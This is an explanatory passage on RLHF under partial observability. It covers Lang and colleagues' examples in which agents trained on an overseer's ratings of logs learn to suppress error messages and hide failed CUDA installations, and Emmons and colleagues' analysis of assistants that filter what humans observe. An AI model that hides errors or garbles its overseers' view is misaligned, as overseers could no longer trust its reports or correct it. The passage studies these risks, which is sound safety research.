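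No value of q makes the quiet installation look best, because skipping the installation leaves the same log as a quiet success, with no risk of a visible failure. To get the behaviour she wants, the overseer would have to rate a visible failure above a silent log and a silent log above a visible success, which doesn't match what she believes.

Sometimes even insincere ratings don't help. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the best of three actions usually leaves the same log as the second action and occasionally the same log as the third. If the overseer rates the second action's log higher, the agent chooses the second action, which always produces that log, and if she rates the third action's log higher, it chooses the third. Training never favours the best action, whatever rule she uses to choose between logs.

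Filan suggests that overjustification is a loss the overseer bears because she suspects the agent may be deceiving her, and that an agent that works to keep her informed may be welcome. Emmons agrees about the loss but doesn't consider overjustification a new danger. He points out that it reflects a useful incentive, since an agent trained on her estimates also gains by correcting those that are too low. The loss is small in the NumPy example, but in the CUDA example with p = 0.1 it is 3.5 per run, which is more than the drivers are worth.

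### Predicted and simulated thresholds

Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by simulation. They calculated a synthetic overseer's choice probabilities for pairs of runs, fitted a reward to each state by logistic regression, and computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. They kept p at 0.5 and varied r and the overseer's belief. In the CUDA example, the agent switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly at the predicted threshold. In the NumPy example, the results matched the formula except in four settings, where the agent chose verbose logging although the formula predicted skipping the installation.

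The mismatch may come from fitting one reward to each state. With such rewards, replacing a stop with a failed NumPy installation must lower the return by the same amount whether or not Python is already installed. The overseer's apparent returns fall by 1 without Python and by 1 + 5q with it. Any compromise between these two drops will tend to value skipping too little and failure too much, and both errors favour the verbose installation.

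The synthetic overseer is built to follow the model, so the simulations confirm the calculations but can't show how suspicious real readers of logs are. Measuring that requires experiments with people.

### Comparisons as revision

RLHF can be a form of repeated revision in which the fitted reward function is the proxy and developers can replace it after each new batch of comparisons. In the CUDA example, the omitted attribute is whether the installation worked when the log doesn't mention it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's overseer would see this at the start of every round and change the proxy to account for it. The overseer who reads logs cares about it just as much, but she always gives a hidden failure and a decision to stop the same rating.

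Further batches don't improve the proxy unless something changes her belief. If it stays the same, she will rate silent logs as before, and more comparisons will only give the developers a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Suppose that h = 0.5 and r = 1, and that she starts to inspect computers whose logs have no mention of CUDA. The trained agent is hiding its errors, so she finds a failed installation every time. If her initial belief counts as two earlier cases, one success and one failure, then five observations of the omitted attribute raise h to 6/7. She now values every later log with no mention of CUDA at −4.14, slightly less than a visible failure, so the next round of training produces an agent that shows its errors.

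Filan points out that her belief has to fit the policy that training produces, which itself depends on her belief. In the CUDA example, any h below 5/6 leads the agent to hide its errors. Every silent log then conceals a failure, so h should have been 1. With h above 5/6, the agent installs openly and leaves no silent logs, so nothing contradicts her suspicion. Open installation is therefore the only outcome consistent with her belief. It is the best policy when p = 0.5, but not when p = 0.1, where the agent should stop and she should trust it when it does. But if she did trust it, training would teach it to hide failures. Emmons says that the paper analyses only the properties of a policy that is already optimal for RLHF, not how training might reach a good equilibrium.

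### Knowing the policy instead of seeing the result

In an appendix, Lang and colleagues consider an overseer who knows the agent's exact policy and how the environment responds to each action, and who updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. They prove that for her, J_obs equals J for every policy, even if the log is empty.

This is because her errors cancel out. Suppose p = 0.5 and r = 1, and she sees no log at all. If she knows that the agent installs CUDA openly after the drivers, she values every run at 3.5, which is the correct average, although each run is really worth either 11 or −4. She would value the policy of hiding errors at 3 and the policy of stopping at 1, so she would rank all three correctly. With a log, she'd be right more often about individual runs, but the averages would be the same.

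To do this, she has to value the same log differently depending on which agent produced it. A log that mentions only the drivers is worth 1 from an agent that always stops and −5 from one that hides its errors. The overseer in the main model doesn't know which policy produced a run, so she gives both logs the same value.

It isn't enough for her beliefs to be accurate on average. Suppose that, early in training, half of the runs with silent logs are decisions to stop and half are hidden failures. An h of 0.5 is then exactly right for those runs, but training on her judgements still leads the agent to hide its errors, as the table for the CUDA example shows. Emmons makes a similar point with a robot working in a room without a camera. An overseer may have a perfectly calibrated prior about what the robot does there and still be unable to give it good feedback.

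Lang and colleagues call the exception unrealistic. Nobody can normally write down the exact policy of a large neural network, and the overseer would also need to know p. If she knew both, she could calculate each policy's value directly, without comparing runs. The exception is still useful because it shows that knowing how the agent behaves can substitute for seeing what it does. For example, if a technical restriction guaranteed that the agent couldn't redirect error messages, h would be 0, and a silent log would reliably mean that the agent had stopped.

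The overseer's beliefs about the agent can matter even when she sees a whole run. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a person who prefers the shorter of two routes because she assumes the trained agent will follow it perfectly. If the agent is likely to make mistakes on that route, she should prefer the longer one. In a study with human participants, priming people with different beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences.

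### What the model leaves out

The model assumes an idealized overseer. She considers every run that could have produced a log, gives each a probability and averages their returns, and her values never change. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people do none of this precisely, and that in a complex environment they would form beliefs about a few important features of the state instead of all of it. They expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as those in the model. Developers could try to account for what the overseer can't see, but this doesn't always remove the ambiguity about what she wants.

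Unlike the overseer, the agent sees the entire state. Filan suspects that the results would still hold if the agent only saw more than the overseer does. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies the reverse case, in which the system receives only text, clicks or other surface signals and must infer the user's goals and state of mind. A reward model that uses beliefs about these hidden facts can distinguish histories that a model based on the signals alone cannot, but whether this helps depends on how accurate the beliefs are.

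Emmons also sees a partial view as a way to represent limited reasoning. A chess program that searches more positions than its opponent in effect has access to facts about the game that the opponent can't see, although both see the same board. The paper proves nothing about this interpretation. If this interpretation holds, a complete log wouldn't be enough for an overseer who lacks the time or skill to work out what the log implies.

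Finally, the log depends only on the state of the computer, and not directly on what the agent does or says. A failure with an error message and a failure without one are separate states in the model, each with a fixed log entry. The model therefore leaves out agents that report on their own work. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI system that manages someone's assets and tells her they are growing when they aren't. She would be like the hospital manager who relies on readmission records kept by the staff on the bonus scheme.

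## Recovering the true objective when the overseer's blind spots are known

In the installation examples, the overseer rated logs, and the developers treated her ratings as ratings of the runs behind the logs. Suppose they now know which log she read each time and what she believed about the runs that could have produced it. In an early experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that developers who knew what these people believed could treat the approval as approval of grasping, which is what the people thought they saw. How much of the overseer's true objective could developers with this knowledge recover?

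### Two kinds of month and one signal

The hospital manager provides the smallest case. A normal month is worth 0 to her and a bad month −8. If she sees only waiting times, her estimate of the chance of a bad month stays at 25%, so she values every month at −2.

Suppose the developers know both the 25% and the −2. They need a value n for a normal month and a value b for a bad one such that 0.75n + 0.25b = −2. The true values fit, but so do n = −2 and b = −2, which would mean the manager doesn't care about readmissions, and n = −4 and b = 4, which would mean she wants more of them. Adding t to n and subtracting 3t from b turns any solution into another. The developers would learn even less from comparisons, because she would be choosing between two identical signals and would pick each half the time, so any values would fit.

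Suppose she reads the complaints. She puts the chance of a bad month at 1/2 after a full mailbag and 1/7 after a thin one. With β = 1 in the choice rule for comparisons, she prefers a month with a thin mailbag about 95% of the time, from which the developers infer a difference in value of 2.86. They know that a full mailbag raises her probability of a bad month by 5/14, so they divide 2.86 by 5/14 and get 8, the true difference in value between a good month and a bad one. Developers who know her beliefs can therefore recover exactly how much she cares about avoiding bad months, even though the mailbag is a poor guide to whether any particular month is bad.

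Given enough comparisons, noise in what the overseer sees therefore need not prevent developers from recovering her values. Lang and colleagues prove a more general version for an overseer who updates by Bayes' rule and rules out no run in advance. If her signals are only noisy versions of the runs, her choices determine the objective even when the developers don't know which signal she received.

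### The general statement

The overseer's beliefs form a matrix B, with one row for each signal and one column for each run. Each entry is the probability she gives to that run after that signal. If G lists the return of each run, then BG lists the return she expects after each signal. For the manager who sees only waiting times, B is the single row (0.75, 0.25).

The kernel of B, ker B, is the set of changes to the returns that leave the worth of every signal the same. For that manager, it consists of the multiples of (1, −3).

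The returns of different runs are also related, because runs that share states share some of their rewards. Let Γ be the matrix that turns a list of rewards into a list of returns. Its image, im Γ, is the set of all lists of returns that rewards can produce.

By Theorem 5.2, an objective G̃ leads to exactly the same choice probabilities as the true objective G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ is in both ker B and im Γ

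and c is a constant. Lang and colleagues call such an objective feedback-compatible. They call the overlap of ker B and im Γ the ambiguity, because no amount of her feedback can reveal differences that lie in it. If the overlap contains only zero, her choices determine the objective up to a constant.

The overseer's choice between two signals depends only on the difference in their value, and each difference gives a different probability. Two objectives therefore produce the same choice probabilities exactly when their values for each signal differ by the same constant c. Each row of B sums to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to the value of every signal. After subtracting c, the remaining difference between the objectives does not change any signal's value, so it is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because subtracting one set of rewards from another gives a set of rewards.

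If the overseer sees every run in full, B is the identity matrix, its kernel is zero, and the theorem reduces to the earlier result for full observation. If the run determines the signal and some runs share a signal, there are fewer signals than runs, so ker B is nonzero. The developers then have to rely on the structure of returns.

### Two installations, two outcomes

In the NumPy example, that structure is enough. Suppose the overseer assigns a probability of 0.9 to a quiet success when the log shows only Python. Every other run produces a unique log.

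The developers first compare two runs without Python. In one the agent does nothing, and in the other it tries to install NumPy and fails. The overseer rates the second run 1 lower, so a failure is worth 1 less than doing nothing. The developers then compare a log that shows only Python with one that shows Python and a failed NumPy installation. If the overseer were sure that the first log meant no attempt, the gap would again be 1, because the same two rewards are involved. The gap is actually 5.5. The extra 4.5 is what she adds for the possibility of an unlogged success, and dividing it by 0.9, the probability she assigns to that success, gives its true value of 5. The same calculation removes the ambiguity for any probability above 0.

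In the CUDA example, where suppressing errors doesn't change the log of a success, the developers learn only the average value of a success with errors suppressed and a success with errors visible, weighted by the overseer's beliefs. If she thinks the two are equally likely, an objective that adds t to the return of the first and subtracts t from the return of the second fits her choices perfectly. When half of all installations succeed and r = 1, an agent trained on this objective hides its errors whenever t is above 0.5, although a success is truly worth 11 either way.

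A completely empty log is also ambiguous, because the agent may have done nothing or may have tried to install CUDA without the drivers and hidden the failure. The developers therefore lack the clear reference run they had for NumPy. If the overseer thinks the two explanations of every silent log are equally likely, an objective that assigns −5 to stopping after the drivers and 1 to a hidden failure fits her feedback as well as the true objective, which assigns 1 to stopping and −5 to a hidden failure.

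This second ambiguity depends on Lang and colleagues' simplifying assumption that she is equally suspicious of an empty log and of one that shows only the drivers. If she were more suspicious of one, the developers would have, after accounting for the value of the drivers, two differently weighted averages of the same two values and could solve for both.

### Training that accounts for her view

Lang and colleagues tried this with a synthetic overseer in four settings, all with r = 1. They kept the usual fitting procedure but made it predict her choices from her beliefs about each log. In the table, p is again the chance that an installation succeeds, h is her probability that a silent log conceals a failure, and q is her probability that it conceals a success.

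| Setting | Ordinary method | Method that models her view | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, p = 0.5, h = 0.5 | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | Install, show errors |
| CUDA, p = 0.1, h = 0.9 | Install, show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, q = 0.9 | Skip | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, p = 0.5, q = 0.1 | Install with verbose log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

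The new method found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the ordinary one in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the CUDA success to luck, since the theory predicts that ambiguity remains there. All ten training runs ended with the same policy, so the luck was probably in which compatible objective the fitting procedure tends to settle on. Only the two NumPy successes are reliable, and those settings were a favourable test because the procedure received the overseer's exact beliefs and choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs.

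An agent trained this way may look worse to the overseer. In the second row, she assigns a value of −4.4 to the log of the agent that stops, while the agent that installs openly earns −2.5 on average. If she later judged the agents by their logs, she would go back to the worse one.

Lang and colleagues also warn that some compatible objectives lead to worse policies than ordinary training does. In the second CUDA setting, for example, suppose the fitting procedure had produced an objective in which stopping is worth −9 and a hidden failure −3.89. A silent log would then be worth 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × (−3.89) = −4.4, the same as under the true objective, so the overseer would make the same choices. The best policy under this objective is to install and hide errors, which is worth −3.4 under the true objective, compared with −2.5 for the policy from ordinary training.

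### Choosing among objectives that fit

Developers who can't narrow down the objective could at least act cautiously, for example by using Lazzati and Metelli's rule, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In their small experiment, a simulated person called Alice attaches values to three kinds of object on a road. The algorithm estimates how much she prefers a policy of always steering right to one of always steering left. The true answer is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback leave every answer from −0.62 to 1.02 possible. The algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary objective that fits the feedback could be wrong by 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which policy she prefers. Lazzati and Metelli built the algorithm for this kind of estimate and leave most other uses, such as choosing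 an agent's policy, to future work.

The rule is hard to apply to the CUDA example because a compatible objective can make stopping arbitrarily bad, so the worst-case loss has no limit. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by restricting every reward to between 0 and 1. Developers could also use what they know about the overseer. If they are sure that she never prefers an outcome because it is hidden, then showing errors is at least as good as hiding them under every remaining objective, and the agent has no reason to hide them. Developers might still not know whether the agent should attempt the installation, and they would have to think of concealment before they could rule it out.

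### Beliefs about features

A matrix with a column for every possible run is impractical outside small examples. Lang and Forré assume instead that the overseer notices a limited number of features. Her belief about a run is a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present. To rate the run, she multiplies each strength by the weight she gives that feature and adds the results. For simplicity, they assume she can state this rating as a number.

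In the example, a child named Alice (not the simulated Alice) rates four stories. The developers know the feature strengths but not the weights she gives them.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 together give weights of 2 for non-linear storytelling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. The four ratings determine all four weights, so the developers can predict her rating of any other story whose features they know.

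Without story 3, none of the stories is scary, so any weight on scariness fits. Three stories are enough only if the developers know something more. In Lang and Forré's version, the developers know that a child's weight on scariness is always the opposite of the weight on moral lessons, so the weight on scariness is again 1.

Lang and Forré call the general condition completeness. It holds if the true feature strengths of every possible run are a linear combination of the strengths she believes she sees across everything she rates, so she can be wrong about particular runs. A weaker condition may be enough when the developers have extra knowledge of her weights, as with the three stories. In another example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code for vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and misses the only vulnerability. The developers then cannot tell from her ratings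 how much she dislikes vulnerabilities, and an objective that rewards vulnerabilities fits the ratings. Adding a fifth block, with a vulnerability that she does notice, removes the ambiguity even though she still misses the other one. The developers can recover the weight of an attribute that she often overlooks, provided that she sometimes perceives it and they know when she does.

### Asking about what is missing

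The fifth block of code raises the question of how to choose what to show people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns from demonstrations. For example, someone teaching it to carry a cup of coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. An earlier method by the same group sorts features such as these distances into those the person taught well, those the demonstrations leave underspecified, and those irrelevant to the task.

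Merker and colleagues use this sorting to set the robot's starting beliefs about the person's weights. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, treats every possible weight on an underspecified feature as equally likely, and assumes the weights on irrelevant features are close to zero. It then shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better, choosing the pair whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. Because most of the uncertainty concerns the underspecified features, the two movements tend to differ in those. The robot also tells the person which features to focus on.

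In simulation, the new starting beliefs improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the starting beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved how well the robot recovered the person's objective, and each made the other more effective. The method assumes that a person who receives an explanation ignores the other features. If people don't, the robot will attribute some of their preferences to the wrong feature.

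The people in this study could see the feature but had not paid attention to it. Telling an overseer to concentrate would not help if the logs she reads are identical, but she can still judge outcomes she has not been shown. Lang and Forré allow the material she rates to include simulated situations made to probe her opinions. The developers could describe two CUDA installations that both succeed, one with error messages suppressed, and ask which she prefers. Her answer would settle the ambiguity about successes without anyone observing a real installation, and a similar question would settle the ambiguity about failures. However, the developers would need to know which question to ask. Merker and colleagues also start from a list of candidate features, and an attribute missing from that list will not prompt a question.

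### When the developers are wrong about her beliefs

All these methods require the developers to know what the overseer believes, and Lang and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may differ from one person to another. Theorem 5.4 limits the effect of small errors in the developers' model of those beliefs. Suppose that the ambiguity is zero and that the developers' version of B differs from the true one by at most ρ, for small enough ρ. If they choose the objective that comes closest to matching what each signal is worth to the overseer, the error in the inferred returns is at most ρ times the size of G times a factor that depends on B. This also limits how much worse the resulting policy can be. The factor can be large when the overseer's beliefs barely distinguish one set of returns from another, and the theorem doesn't apply if any ambiguity remains.

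The NumPy example shows the effect of larger errors. If her true probability of a quiet success is q and the developers assume q̂, they infer that the success is worth 5q/q̂. Suppose q = 0.5, p = 0.5 and r = 1. If they assume 0.55, they infer 4.55 instead of 5, and the agent still installs quietly, which is worth 2. If they assume more than 0.625, the inferred value drops below 4 and the agent switches to verbose logging, which is worth 1.5. The ordinary method produces an agent that skips the installation, which is worth 0, so in this example any value of q̂ gives a better result than treating her as if she saw everything.

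That isn't always true. If only one installation in ten succeeds, the agent should skip NumPy, which is what the ordinary method has it do. Developers who assume a probability below about 0.28 infer that a success is worth more than 9, so they train the agent to attempt installations that usually fail.

The developers can't detect the mistake from her comparisons, because every q̂ above 0 reproduces her choices exactly, with a different value for the success. Lang and colleagues cite a related result by Mindermann and Armstrong, that one cannot learn both people's values and their way of choosing without further assumptions. The developers need other evidence of her beliefs. They could ask her how likely she thinks a quiet success is, or show her a few complete runs. Once she has rated a success she can see, they know it is worth 5 and can work out q from her rating of the silent log. Lang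 and colleagues likewise suggest combining a few labor-intensive evaluations under full observation with many easier ones under partial observation. Either way, the developers would have to repeat the check as her beliefs about the agent changed.

Lang and Forré try to weaken the requirement. Their developers don't need Alice's exact list of features, only a model that covers hers, which means it can represent every combination of true and perceived value that hers can. If a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any objective in it that fits her ratings gives the correct returns. A broader model needs more data, so adding a fifth candidate feature to Alice's stories would require at least a fifth story. As a preliminary idea, they propose building covering models from the internal representations of large general-purpose AI models, since researchers have had some success translating these into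 concepts that people recognise.

A covering model still has to represent what the overseer believes about each thing she rates, including her mistakes. In the first version of the code example, she approves of the vulnerable block as much as if it were secure, so developers who assumed that she had noticed the vulnerability would conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities.

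## Helpful assistants that reduce what the human can observe

The installation agent hid its errors because training rewarded it for logs that looked good to the overseer. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant sometimes has reason to hide things from the human even when its payoff is exactly hers. The best such assistant may show her less than it could in order to pass on what it knows, to learn what she wants, or to keep her from making mistakes.

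### A shared payoff that only the human knows

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on parameters, written θ, that the human knows and the assistant doesn't. In a coding task, for example, θ could be the set of tests that the finished program should pass (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025, *AssistanceZero*). The assistant starts with a probability for each possible θ, rather than a proxy, and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. This inference replaces the step of revising the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

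Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive for deception, because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward rather than human feedback. In their version, both players see the whole state of the world, and only θ is hidden. Emmons and colleagues instead study partially observable assistance games, in which each player receives a separate signal whose probabilities depend on the state and on both players' actions. The assistant's actions can therefore change what the human sees as well as what happens.

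Most of their results concern optimal policy pairs, meaning a policy for the human and one for the assistant that together earn the highest average reward. The assistant in such a pair can be more open than an agent trained on ratings. Suppose the assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and both players get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when CUDA works and both get 0.5 on average, so the optimal assistant reveals its failures.

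### When an action counts as interference

An action is observation interference if the assistant could have taken another action that has the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the human a strictly more informative signal. The signal she receives is then a garbling of the one she could have had. Leaving logging off in the example above is interference, but skipping a report because writing it would delay the work is not, since writing the report and skipping it affect the world differently.

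Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can take it into account, as the hospital manager could with the doctored records. The human can still do this if the assistant changes its policy between rounds, provided she knows the starting policy and the rule for changing it.

### Passing on what the assistant knows

Suppose the human asks for a list of the ten versions of CUDA. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the rest of her software. Only the assistant can see which versions are compatible. It can remove versions from the list but can't message her. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that she can install any version she sees.

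In the formal version of this example, every combination with at least one usable version is equally likely. If she saw a full list with three available versions, each would have a 4/7 chance of working. Averaged over all possible full lists, she would choose a working version 53% of the time, compared with 100% from the filtered list. Every optimal policy pair therefore includes interference. She doesn't need a special understanding with the assistant, because she can take the list at face value.

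The incentive disappears if the assistant has no private information, meaning that the human can use her own observations to work out everything it has observed. Some optimal pair then contains no interference. To prove this, Emmons and colleagues take an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes and replace each interfering action with the more informative one. The reward stays the same because the human can garble the richer signal herself and act as she would have before. She couldn't do this with the list of versions, because she doesn't know which ones to cross out.

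The incentive to interfere also disappears if the assistant can send the human everything it has observed. But this result assumes that communication takes no time or effort and that the human always understands the messages. Emmons and colleagues expect neither assumption to hold reliably in practice, so they think interference will matter even for assistants that can message their users.

### Judging the whole policy

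The human does better with the filtered list than with the full one. Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with Blackwell's theorem by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. If the assistant removed versions at random, the human would only lose information. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible ones, she learns that every version on the list is both available and compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. Neither list is a garbling of the other, because the full list contains no information about compatibility and the filtered one omits versions that are available but incompatible.

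A policy interferes as a whole if another policy has the same effects on the world and the same immediate rewards, but gives a more informative signal to a human who knows which policy the assistant is following. Emmons and colleagues prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal pair of human and assistant policies without such interference. At each step, they consider the assistant policies that belong to an optimal pair and pick the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state, measured by entropy. No other policy in this set can be more informative, since the chosen one already leaves her least uncertain. A policy outside the set can't be more informative either, because she could garble its signal and earn the same reward, which would put it in the set.

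Whether an action counts as interference can depend on whether it is judged alone or as part of a whole policy. Suppose the human sees a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold, and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. An assistant with better information could replace this number with its estimate of the temperature. Each replacement is interference on its own, but under this policy she learns more from the estimates than she would from the random numbers. In contrast, an assistant that knows a door is locked can interfere by leaving it alone, because trying the handle in front of her would have shown her that it is locked.

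The theorem guarantees only that some optimal pair is free of interference, and the human needs to know the policy to benefit. If she takes the filtered list at face value, she is right about the attribute that matters for this choice and still installs a working version, but she wrongly concludes that the missing versions are unavailable.

### Drawing out what the human wants

An assistant may also interfere with what the human observes because she has information it needs. Suppose she has to choose between two nodes (computers) on a shared cluster. She has a strong preference between nodes built around graphics processors (GPUs) and nodes built around ordinary processors (CPUs), and a weak preference between AMD and Intel CPUs. The assistant doesn't know her preferences, and will later have to choose a GPU or CPU node for her. Getting what she prefers is worth 1 now and 10 later.

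Suppose both currently available nodes are CPU nodes, one AMD and one Intel, and each of her preferences is equally likely to go either way. If the assistant shows her the nodes as they are, she picks her favourite brand, worth 1. The assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs, so its later choice is a guess worth 5 on average, for a total of 6. If it instead presents one node as a GPU node, she chooses by her stronger preference, between CPU and GPU. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, worth 0.5 on average, but the assistant's later choice is certain to be right, worth 10, for a total of 10.5.

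She could achieve the same total without interference by following a code, such as picking the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. But she would have to ignore her immediate preference, and the assistant would have to know the code. More generally, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what an assistant learns from a human's action depends on her entire policy. Emmons and colleagues consider such codes implausible. They prove that neither codes nor interference is needed if the human and the assistant can send each other messages. A channel only from the assistant to the human isn't enough, because the assistant needs to learn her preference.

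If the assistant and the human can communicate in both directions, the assistant can ask questions. Emmons and colleagues point out that repeated questions become cumbersome when there are many decisions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built language-model assistants that ask a question only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the user. In a test on household tasks, these assistants satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask for clarification, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased, so an assistant may not ask questions even when it can.

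Withholding information can also encourage people to be candid when their interests conflict. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models a firm whose AI assistant gives two workers a forecast before they report their preferences to each other. A precise forecast can tempt them to exaggerate, so the firm may do better with a vaguer one. However, the firm's choice can leave the workers worse off than if they had talked directly without any forecast. In an assistance game, the assistant can't gain at the human's expense in this way, because they share one reward.

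### Sparing an error-prone human a harder choice

The last incentive doesn't require either player to have private information. Suppose the human must choose between two flags for a terminal command. One is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which shows which flag is better and by how much, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag. She chooses by the rule that Lang and colleagues use for comparisons, so she errs more often when the flags seem closer in value. The table uses β = 1.

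| What she learns | Difference in value she expects | Chance of choosing the better flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The two cases for the manual average 3.86, less than the 3.93 she gets with the summary. She does worse with the manual because she sometimes learns from it that the choice hardly matters, and she then chooses less carefully. Emmons and colleagues describe the manual as longer and easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include its length.

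The summary's advantage in this example is small, at most about 0.09 at any β, and the manual is better when β is below about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues prove that a sufficiently erratic human always does at least as well with the extra information. A fairly reliable human does better without it if that information reveals only how much better the best option is, and not which option is best. (The printed version of this second result has the inequality reversed.) A human who never errs does equally well either way, so the incentive to withhold information disappears for both very erratic and perfectly rational people.

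More information can also make real people less accurate. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, used data from earlier experiments in which people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. People were right 79% of the time on their own and 76% when they saw a machine-learning model's prediction. When people identified objects in noisy images, model suggestions raised their accuracy from 77% to 85%. Giacchetta and colleagues trained a policy to decide when to show the extra information. At best, it reached 81% accuracy on emails and 86% on images.

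They then compared this policy with letting people decide for themselves when to ask for help, in two studies with 545 participants in total. The policy led to higher accuracy on images (80% versus 77%) but made no significant difference on emails. The model's advice could be wrong, so the email results may reflect misplaced trust in it. These results don't show that people choose worse when they correctly learn that little is at stake.

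Human error can also favour disclosure if whoever controls the information has interests that differ from the human's. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model of error to online platforms that want users to accept offers. The platform's best policy is to give all sufficiently good offers the same badge and describe the rest individually. If the user is perfectly rational, the platform extends the badge to worse offers until she is only just willing to accept a badged one. An error-prone user would accept such an offer only about half the time, so the platform does better by giving fewer offers the badge and describing more of them individually. The paper also gives an example in which an error-prone user prefers a less informative signal, as in the case of the manual.

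### Five products

Emmons and colleagues explore these trade-offs in a simulated game with five products. Each product has two ratings, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human can see the first rating of every product. The assistant can see the second rating of some products, and can hide a fixed number of products from her. Its best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest second ratings, treating any rating it can't see as 0.5. She then chooses among the remaining products by the first rating alone, and β sets how consistently she picks the highest.

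The experiments ran 30,000 simulated rounds for each setting. In one, the assistant saw two ratings and β ranged from 0.01 to 100. In the other, the number of ratings it saw ranged from 0 to 5. The rewards appear in a chart, but they can be calculated exactly for a human who chooses at random (β close to 0) and for one who always picks the highest first rating she sees (very large β).

| Products hidden | Random choice, assistant sees 2 ratings | Highest visible rating, assistant sees 0 | Highest visible rating, assistant sees 2 | Highest visible rating, assistant sees 5 |
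|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the human chooses at random, the assistant should hide four products and in effect choose for her, even though it sees only two ratings and she sees five. If she always picks the highest rating, it should hide no products when it sees no ratings, one when it sees two, and two or three when it sees all five. This matches the pattern Emmons and colleagues found. The more the assistant knows that she doesn't, the more it can gain by interfering, but each product it hides also removes a rating that only she could see.

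### What a filtered view does to revision

Suppose the overseer of the content feed has an assistant that sees all four attributes and shares her utility function. When the feed is at (5, 5, 7, 1), the assistant could show her these levels or only recommend adding well-being (D) to the proxy. She could work out the recommendation from the levels, so sending only the recommendation is interference. If the recommendation is right, she loses nothing in that round, and an error-prone overseer might do better without the numbers.

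But this relies on the assistant being right about what she might value. If none of the objectives it considers possible includes well-being, it will recommend keeping ad revenue and engagement (A + B). An overseer who saw the levels would notice that D had fallen to 1 and reject the advice. If she sees only the recommendation, she has no reason to object. The assistant won't correct itself either, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. The list of possible objectives that replaced the proxy can also omit an attribute, and the assistant may then judge information about that attribute not worth showing.

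The theorems rule this out by assuming that the true θ is among the possibilities and that both players know the structure of the game. A shared goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the overseer will keep seeing the omitted attributes. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models an AI system with a private observation and a human whose correction depends on what she believes about it.

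Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when interference occurs and let them override it. For example, the list of CUDA versions could end with a note that it omits four incompatible versions, and a button to show them. Their result on two-way communication implies that a rule against interference need not lower the reward if messages themselves don't lower it and both players play optimally. In practice, messages take time to read, and a busy overseer may prefer the filtered list.

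### From optimal play to trained assistants

These results describe what the best assistant would do, which may differ from what training produces. Finding an optimal pair of policies is computationally intractable in general. Emmons and colleagues note that this can make interference more or less likely, depending on whether good policies that interfere are easier or harder to find than good policies that don't. They tested their theory only on simulated humans and call for experiments with real ones. No published study appears to have checked whether trained assistants hide information for any of the three reasons.

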